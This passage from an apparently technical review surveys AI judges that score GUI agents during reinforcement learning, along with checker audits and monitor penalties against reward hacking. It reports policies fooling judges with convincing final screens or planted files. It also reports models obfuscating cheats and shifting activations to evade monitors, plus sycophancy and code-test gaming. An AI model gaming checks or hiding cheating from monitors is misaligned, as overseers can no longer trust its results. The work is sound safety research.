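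Without repeated probes, ProRe agreed with the benchmark's checkers on an average of 93.7% of episodes across three agents, compared with 88.4% for the best judge that used only recordings. ProRe cost about $0.06 per task, which would come to about $3,200 for 54,000 training episodes, and probing would also take time on each device. Dai and colleagues used the verdicts to choose among repeated attempts at a task but left reinforcement learning to future work.

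VAGEN starts with the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's steps, then looks at earlier screenshots if the outcome is unclear. It operates the device only if it still lacks evidence, and on a desktop it can also run commands to inspect files and settings. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the verifier, its verdicts matched human judgments on 92.9% of desktop episodes from a strong agent and 93.4% from a weak one. ProRe's verdicts matched on 87.3% and 88.4% with the same model.

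VAGEN rejected fewer successes and accepted fewer failures, unlike voting or a strict reviewer, which did not reduce both errors. On the weak agent's episodes, it accepted 90.1% of successes, compared with 79.4% for the ZeroGUI-style judge. The published figures imply that it accepted about 5% of failures, half the other judge's rate. When Cui and colleagues removed the tools for operating the device, agreement with the benchmark's test scripts fell from 83.1% to 78.5% for the strong agent and from 85.0% to 79.2% for the weak one.

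UI-TARS-1.5-7B was also trained with several judges on 6,000 generated desktop tasks, with 16 attempts at each. Its success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, rose from 22.4% to 34.3% with VAGEN and to 30.5% with ProRe. One pass over the tasks requires 96,000 verdicts. VAGEN averaged about 15 steps per verdict on this agent's test episodes, so training with VAGEN may have needed roughly 1.5 million calls to a large model.

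VeriCUA trains the judge to decide what to inspect and when to stop. The judge marks each check as satisfied, violated or unresolved, and sends only the unresolved ones to a separate probe, for at most two rounds. During training, the reward is highest for a correct verdict reached without a probe, and the penalty for a wrong verdict is larger if the judge never probed. In one task, the agent had to disable a presentation feature. The trained judge's request specified which menu contained the setting, and the probe found it in two steps, whereas with a vaguer request it failed after nine steps.

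On recorded OSWorld tasks, agreement with the checker rose from 74.1% without probing to 82.0% with up to two rounds of probing. Averaged over three benchmarks, the trained 4-billion-parameter judge reached 74.1%, while GPT-5.4 reached 68.7% with the same probe and worked examples in its prompt. The trained judge used about half as many probe tokens as GPT-5.4.

VeriCUA's results during agent training are less reassuring. Wang and colleagues report a probe rate of only 4.28%, so nearly all verdicts apparently relied on the recording. The judge disagreed with the checker on 18.6% of episodes. Its false-negative rate was 4.6%, so missed successes explain at most 4.6 points of that disagreement. The remaining 14 points must be false acceptances, apart from any unresolved verdicts or checker errors. An untrained version of the judge disagreed on 22.2% of episodes and had a false-negative rate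 of 10.0%, so training seems mainly to have helped the judge recognise successes.

These figures suggest that a policy could get past a judge that probes selectively by making the final screen so convincing that the judge never runs a probe. A developer could counter this by probing a random sample of episodes, however clear they look. A policy might also leave false evidence where the probe checks, such as a file with the right name but the wrong contents. A probe that checks only for the new alarm will not detect that the agent deleted the user's other alarms.

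### The price of rejecting real successes

ZeroGUI and OS-Themis favour precision, arguing that a false acceptance harms training more than a missed success. But a judge can be too strict to teach the agent much. When Wan and colleagues trained UI-TARS on OSWorld tasks, its average real success rate on those tasks over the whole run was 46.6% with the checker's reward, 38.9% with SeekJudge, 37.7% with CUAJudge and 17.6% with OS-Themis. Their paper gives no separate error rates for these runs, but OS-Themis rejected many real successes when they trained Qwen3-VL-8B.

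The ZeroGUI judge accepted only about half of real successes, yet it produced the best agent in its comparison. The number of attempts per task may explain why. Suppose an agent succeeds on 10% of its attempts, and the judge accepts 51% of successes and no failures. In a group of eight attempts, as in the runs of Wan and colleagues, the judge has a 66% chance of accepting none, in which case the group gives GRPO no training signal. In a group of 64, as in ZeroGUI, the chance is under 4%. A strict judge is therefore more practical when the agent can try each task many times, although each extra attempt requires device time and another verdict.

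A judge's strictness also affects which successes the agent learns from. Learning to finish on the alarm list is harmless, but for some tasks the same strictness might discourage the agent from using a good method whose result is hard to see.

### Judges tested in training and on recordings

| Judge | Agent trained on its verdicts? | J and G on the same training episodes? |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI | Yes, on desktop and phone tasks | Not reported |
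| OS-Themis | Yes, on desktop and phone tasks | Yes, for one agent model |
| SeekJudge | Yes, on desktop tasks | Yes, for one agent model |
| OS-Shepherd | None reported | – |
| ProRe | Yes, by Cui and colleagues | Not reported |
| VAGEN | Yes, on desktop tasks | Not reported |
| VeriCUA | Yes, on desktop tasks | Overall agreement only |

A training run tests a judge harder than a recorded test does, but how much harder varies. In the OSWorld experiment with OS-Themis and SeekJudge, the policy attempted each task hundreds of times. Cui and colleagues spread their training over 6,000 tasks, so the policy had fewer chances to learn a cheat specific to one task. It could still learn a general habit, such as stopping before the last tap.

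The ZeroGUI gains also depend on an unusual final stage, in which the agent trained on the benchmark's own test tasks with the judge's verdicts as the reward. Without that stage, UI-TARS's success rate on OSWorld rose by 0.5 points instead of 2.5. OSWorld's checker produced the final scores, so the improvement on those tasks is real, but it is weaker evidence of how the agent would do on new ones.

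## Frozen judges, refreshed judges and checker audits

Even a well-designed judge has weaknesses that a policy may find, so a developer has to decide whether to change the judge during training. A frozen judge keeps the same weights and prompt throughout. The developer retrains a refreshed judge or rewrites its prompt during the run, using the policy's newer episodes. A policy can fool either kind, so the developer also needs a checker audit, which compares the judge's rulings on a sample of episodes with those of a checker or a person.

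### The case for and against a frozen judge

A frozen judge applies the same standard at step 10 and step 500, apart from sampling noise. If J rises from 40% to 75% on the same tasks, the policy must have changed, though not necessarily for the better. The policy also has no way to influence the judge's training. (A developer who uses another company's model as the judge needs to fix its version, because an update would change the standard.)

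The drawback of freezing a judge is that its weaknesses remain. A judge that accepts the unsaved alarm screen half the time will keep doing so, and each acceptance reinforces the cheat. Measurements of the judge also go out of date. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for scoring robots, makes this point about failure detectors with statistical guarantees, which hold for a fixed policy but weaken once a policy trains against the detector.

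How much harm a judge's errors do depends on whether its scores are too high or too low. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model to write explanations using deliberately degraded scorers, while an exact scorer also rated every attempt. The policy exploited scorers that were too generous towards behaviour it could reach. One degraded scorer did little harm, though its scores ended up 0.31 to 0.38 below the exact ones. With that scorer, the true score on new problems rose from 0.73 to 0.88 in one run and 0.84 in another, close to the average of 0.87 from training on exact scores.

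WebRL, an early web-agent project by Qi and colleagues, kept its judge frozen while almost everything around it changed. In each of eight training phases, GPT-4o wrote new tasks modelled on those the agent had failed, and the agent attempted 500 of them. The judge scored the attempts, and the policy trained on the results. Because the new tasks had no checkers, Qi and colleagues had trained the judge beforehand on 12,200 examples from tasks that did, using the checkers' results as labels. The episodes in those examples came partly from WebRL itself and partly from other agents.

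This judge's mistakes could have lasting effects because WebRL stores accepted episodes and reuses some of them. A false acceptance in the first phase could still train the policy in the eighth. A wrongly accepted task also doesn't count as failed, so it isn't used to generate new practice tasks. The agent's overall success still doubled on WebArena-Lite's own tests. On the map website, success rose and then fell, which Qi and colleagues attribute to a trade-off with other sites. An audit of accepted map episodes could have shown whether the judge contributed.

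### The case for and against refreshing the judge

Refreshing the judge can fix a weakness that training has exposed. If the policy starts leaving alarms unsaved, the developer can label some of those episodes as failures and retrain the judge on them. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) used the same idea, collecting comparisons from people throughout training.

But a new judge changes the meaning of J. Suppose the old judge accepts 75% of episodes, and its replacement accepts 50% at the next training step. The policy has hardly changed in one step, so most of the drop comes from the change of judge. To keep the figures comparable, the developer can save a fixed set of episodes with known outcomes and score it with every version of the judge.

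The effect of switching judges also depends on the training method. GRPO compares only episodes in the same group, so it works normally as long as one judge version scores the whole group. A store of accepted episodes like WebRL's would mix old and new standards unless the new judge rescored those episodes.

The source of the new labels is a harder problem. *UI-Genie* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a phone agent and its reward model in turn over three rounds, using fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. At each step of a task, the agent proposed ten actions, the reward model rated them, and the search kept the five most promising paths. The finished attempts that the reward model judged successful became training data for the agent, and their individual steps became training data for the next reward model.

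In this design, the reward model's mistakes can end up in its own training data. If it accepts an attempt that ends on the unsaved alarm screen, UI-Genie labels every action in the attempt as correct, including the one that declares the task complete. The agent then learns to stop at that screen, and the next reward model learns to approve attempts that end there.

Failed attempts can also produce wrong labels. UI-Genie lets the agent continue five times from each intermediate step and marks the step as correct if any continuation succeeds. If the reward model also judges these continuations, and has an independent 10% chance of accepting each failure, a step from which every continuation fails has a 41% chance of being marked correct.

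Xiao and colleagues limit this risk by taking only 59,000 of the reward model's 517,000 examples from the agent's exploration. The others come from existing datasets with known correct actions. Some are successful episodes that the researchers cut short and labelled as failures, which teaches the reward model to reject early stops. An alarm episode cut just before the tap on Save would be a good example of the unsaved screen.

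*CODA* (2025) describes a stricter safeguard for a desktop judge. Its developers trained the judge only on judgments from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro that matched verified outcomes. This removes most false labels but works only for tasks with verifiable outcomes. Yang and colleagues trained their smaller web judge on GPT-4.1's verdicts instead.

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. This is most likely when the evaluator's labels come from the policy's accepted episodes. Independent labels break this feedback loop, at least for the cheats they cover.

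No known experiment compares frozen and refreshed judges in training the same GUI agent. In UI-Genie, the agent, the reward model and the tasks all changed between rounds, so improvement across rounds doesn't isolate the effect of refreshing the reward model.

### Training an attacker to find weaknesses

The closest comparison comes from text and code tasks. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model, the Hacker, to find responses that a frozen reward model overrates, and a second, the Auditor, to recognise those responses from the reward model's internal activations. The Hacker received more reward for responses that also got past the Auditor, and the Auditor trained on the Hacker's latest successes. The researchers kept older exploits in the Auditor's training data so that it wouldn't forget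 them, and the same precaution would suit a refreshed GUI judge.

They then trained a new policy on the original reward multiplied by a power of the Auditor's estimate that the response was genuine. For a separate comparison, they retrained the reward model once on the Hacker's responses and trained a policy with the retrained model. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. In the table, sycophancy means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means passing code tests without solving the problem.

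| Training | Sycophancy | Summary length (tokens) | Gaming of code tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained once | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Original reward model with Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Retraining the reward model removed 73% of the increase in sycophancy, 79% of the increase in length and 46% of the increase in gaming. This is decent evidence that refreshing helps, but retraining also lowered the model's helpfulness score from 79.2 to 70.4. With the Auditor, the score was 78.6.

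Beigi and colleagues attribute the Auditor's advantage to the fact that it filters rewards continuously, whereas retraining the reward model is a one-time fix. But the Auditor was also frozen while the new policy trained, so its advantage may instead come from its access to internal activations or from repeated practice against the Hacker. The experiment didn't include a reward model refreshed several times during a run.

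In the running example, the Auditor could remove the incentive to cheat. Among highly rated responses, genuine ones kept about 80% of their reward and exploits kept about 6%. At those rates, if the unsaved alarm passes half the time, it would earn 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03 on average, while honest attempts would earn at least 0.18 × 0.8 = 0.14 from accepted successes.

That calculation holds only if the Auditor recognises the cheat. Auditors trained on sycophancy detected length exploits fairly well, and vice versa, but transfer between either of these and code gaming, in both directions, was only slightly better than chance. An Auditor trained to spot false claims might similarly miss unsaved forms. The method also needs access to the judge's activations, which companies usually don't provide for closed models.

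### How to run a checker audit

A checker audit estimates how many of the episodes the judge rewards are real successes. At regular intervals, the developer randomly samples episodes the judge has accepted since the last audit, and a checker or a person rules on each one. The developer tracks the false share, which is the share of accepted episodes that failed, and keeps these rulings out of the reward. Wan and colleagues did the equivalent for every episode when they scored their training runs twice, but a sample requires far fewer rulings.

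The auditor needs better evidence than the recording the judge saw. Training usually resets the device after each episode, so the developer has to save the device's final state for randomly chosen episodes before the reset. The auditor can then open the clock app or query its database.

Suppose 30 of 200 accepted episodes turn out to be failures. The estimated false share is 15%, with a 95% margin of error of

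1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) ≈ 0.05

so the true figure probably lies between 10% and 20%. Halving the margin would take four times as many episodes.

An audit that finds no failures in 100 accepted episodes rules out only a failure rate among accepted episodes above about 3%. At a true rate of 3%, the audit would still find no failures about 5% of the time, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. In a run of 54,000 episodes where the judge accepts half, a 3% rate would mean 810 rewarded failures, more than any winning cheat needed to take hold in the maths experiments of Lyu and colleagues.

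A series of audits is more useful than a single one. In the earlier example where J rose by 35 points and G by 10, the share of accepted episodes that were false rose from 20% (8 of every 40) to 43% (32 of every 75). Audits of 200 episodes would estimate these shares to within about 6 and 7 points, respectively, so the rise would be clear. But a rise from 5% to 8% could easily be chance at that sample size.

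These margins assume the episodes are independent, but attempts at the same task often aren't. If the 200 episodes are eight attempts at each of 25 tasks, and outcomes on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, they carry as much information as about 44 independent episodes. The margin then grows from 5 points to about 10.5. Drawing one episode per task avoids most of this problem.

A judge's overall agreement with people doesn't determine its false share, the fraction of accepted episodes that actually failed. *Weblica* reports 88% agreement for its GPT-4o judge. Suppose an agent succeeds on 20 of 100 episodes and a judge with that level of agreement is wrong about 12. If all 12 errors are false acceptances, the judge accepts 32 episodes, and 37.5% of them are false. If all 12 are wrongful rejections, it accepts eight episodes, and none are false.

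The developer also needs a sample of rejected episodes to estimate real success. If f is the false share and w is the share of rejected episodes that actually succeeded, then

G = J × (1 − f) + (1 − J) × w

In the late part of the example, J is 75%, f is 43% and w is 8%, so G is about 45%. Without estimating G, a developer can't tell whether real success is rising or falling when the false share is high. In an experiment by Moya and colleagues, the judge accepted some of the policy's cheats from the start in all three settings. Real success fell throughout in one setting, began to fall later in another, and kept rising in the third.

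If the auditor's rulings were part of the reward, the policy would also train against the auditor, and the audit would no longer be independent. Retraining the judge on audited episodes causes a milder version of this problem, because the judge will look unusually accurate on those episodes. The developer can avoid this by using some audited episodes to repair the judge and then measuring its accuracy on a new sample.

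### Tasks that have no checker

An audit limited to tasks with checkers can miss most of the cheating. Suppose 400 of 1,000 accepted episodes come from tasks with checkers, and 5% of them were wrongly accepted. The other 600 come from open-ended tasks, such as improving a slide's layout, and 30% of them were wrongly accepted. The audit would find an error rate of 5%, but the rate across all 1,000 episodes is 20%.

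Such a difference is plausible, because a task that is hard to check with a program may also be hard for the judge. The policy can see which application it is using, so it can learn to save alarms properly but skip steps when editing slides. The risk is greater if the developer computes the reward with checkers where they exist and with the judge elsewhere. The policy then has little incentive to fool the judge on the checked tasks, and its behavior there can't show what it learns on the others.

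A model that learns to cheat on one kind of task may also cheat on others, which would give an audit some chance of noticing. Beigi and colleagues found that training a Hacker only to game code tests also raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%. But a cheat that depends on one application's screens has no obvious equivalent elsewhere.

People therefore need to label a random sample of episodes from tasks without checkers. At the pace of the *OSReward* labelling, 200 episodes would take about 140 hours. To save time, the developer could use fewer annotators per episode, or audit these tasks less often and accept a wider margin.

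### What to do when the gap widens

When the share of false acceptances rises, the developer can pause training and read them. If the checker is wrong, it needs fixing. If many episodes end on the same unsaved screen, the policy has probably learned a cheat, and further training would reinforce it.

The repair may be simple. Froger and colleagues stopped their agent's template-code exploit by adding one check of the text's style. But other weaknesses may remain. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first cheat, the policy learned another, so the next audit should come soon after a repair.

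Repairing the judge doesn't remove the policy's learned tendency to cheat. Suppose 95% of episodes are now cheats and honest episodes succeed 20% of the time. Even if the repaired judge makes no mistakes, only 1% of episodes pass, and 92% of groups of eight contain no accepted episode to learn from. At an earlier checkpoint where almost every episode was honest, only about 17% of groups would have none, so training should recover much faster from there.

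Returning to an earlier policy requires saved checkpoints and regular audits. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* evaluates its policies every 25 steps. A developer following the same schedule with the weak medical judge could have returned to the policy from step 200, when real quality peaked, instead of keeping the worse one from step 450.

Xu's experiment on video questions also supports acting early, because a penalty for ignoring the order of frames worked best when it began before the habit formed. But a run that had the same penalty from the beginning also developed the habit, with the share of unchanged answers reaching about 89% before falling to 67%. That run lasted 150 steps, so the late penalties, which were applied for only 50, may have needed more steps to work.

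### Whether penalties remove cheating or hide it

Instead of repairing the judge, a developer can add a monitor that looks for cheating and lowers the reward of flagged episodes. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested this approach with Qwen3-4B, a small language model. In the main experiment, the model earned a reward for writing programs that passed a set of tests, but it could cheat by replacing the tests with its own. The researchers could detect this with certainty, so they knew how often the model cheated even when the monitor missed it.

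The researchers tested two kinds of monitor. One was Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model that read the response, and the other was a probe, a small classifier that read the trained model's internal activations. They repeated each experiment ten times and counted a run as hacked if cheating responses outnumbered correct ones or if correctness collapsed. A run not counted as hacked could still contain some cheating.

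With a simple penalty, most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the penalty taught the policy to hide its cheating from both the language-model monitor and the probe. Against the monitor, the policy learned to add explanations and printed test results that made its cheating look legitimate. Against the probe, it first exploited errors that the probe already made, and later changed its internal activations so that the probe gave lower scores.

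Monitors with random errors worked better, even at similar or lower accuracy. Wong and colleagues simulated these monitors by flipping some of the true labels, which left the policy no pattern to exploit. They calculate that with a 90% accurate monitor, cheating earns less on average than an honest attempt. A cheat earns 3.5 points if the monitor misses it and 0.5 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.8. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and earns about 1.25 points on average, after penalties for false alarms.

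By the same arithmetic, a cheat earns more on average than an honest attempt if the monitor catches fewer than 75% of cheats. If the policy learns to evade half of all checks, for example, a cheat earns an average of 2.0 points. The required catch rate is lower on easier tasks, falling to 60% when the success rate is 50%. Without a monitor, the policy hacked in every run on the hardest problems but in only 60% of runs on the easiest.

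Stronger language models made better monitors, although all the models had scored similarly before training. But tricks learned against one monitor also worked on others. In the three runs examined, accuracy fell by 43% for the monitor used in training and by 30% to 34% for three models not used in training. A second model is therefore a poor substitute for a checker or a person in an audit.

Larger penalties reduced cheating but increased the incentive to fool the monitor. At the highest setting, where the penalty grew with the monitor's suspicion score, 40% of runs ended with the policy giving only incorrect answers. Wong and colleagues also tried dropping flagged responses from training instead of penalising them. With the probe, this stopped the policy from changing its activations, but the policy could still cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start. Dropping responses did not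 help with the language-model monitors.

The results were better when the researchers trained a probe on cheating from three earlier runs and then repeated those runs with it. None of the three repeated runs became hacked, and the policy didn't shift its activations. This resembles returning to an earlier checkpoint with a repaired judge. In seven runs that used the training data in a different order, the new probe still suppressed cheating, but the policy learned to shift its activations. Cheating can therefore look under control while the policy is learning to evade the monitor.

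Wong and colleagues then combined a more sensitive threshold, easier problems and a stronger language-model monitor in two other tasks. In medical chat, where the model could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, the combination cut cheating by 23.2 percentage points compared with no monitor. This matched the level of cheating in training without the loophole, and performance did not suffer. In writing biographies, where the model could earn more reward by inventing facts, the combination cut cheating by 86.2 points, while an improved probe cut it by only 9 points.

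The paper's discussion nevertheless states that no method fully removed reward hacking without reducing performance, which doesn't fit its medical result. Penalties can evidently remove nearly all the extra cheating in some settings, but the same general approach failed in most of the first coding runs. For a GUI agent, a drop in flagged episodes could mean that the agent is cheating less or that the monitor is missing the cheating, so the audit has to include episodes the monitor did not flag.
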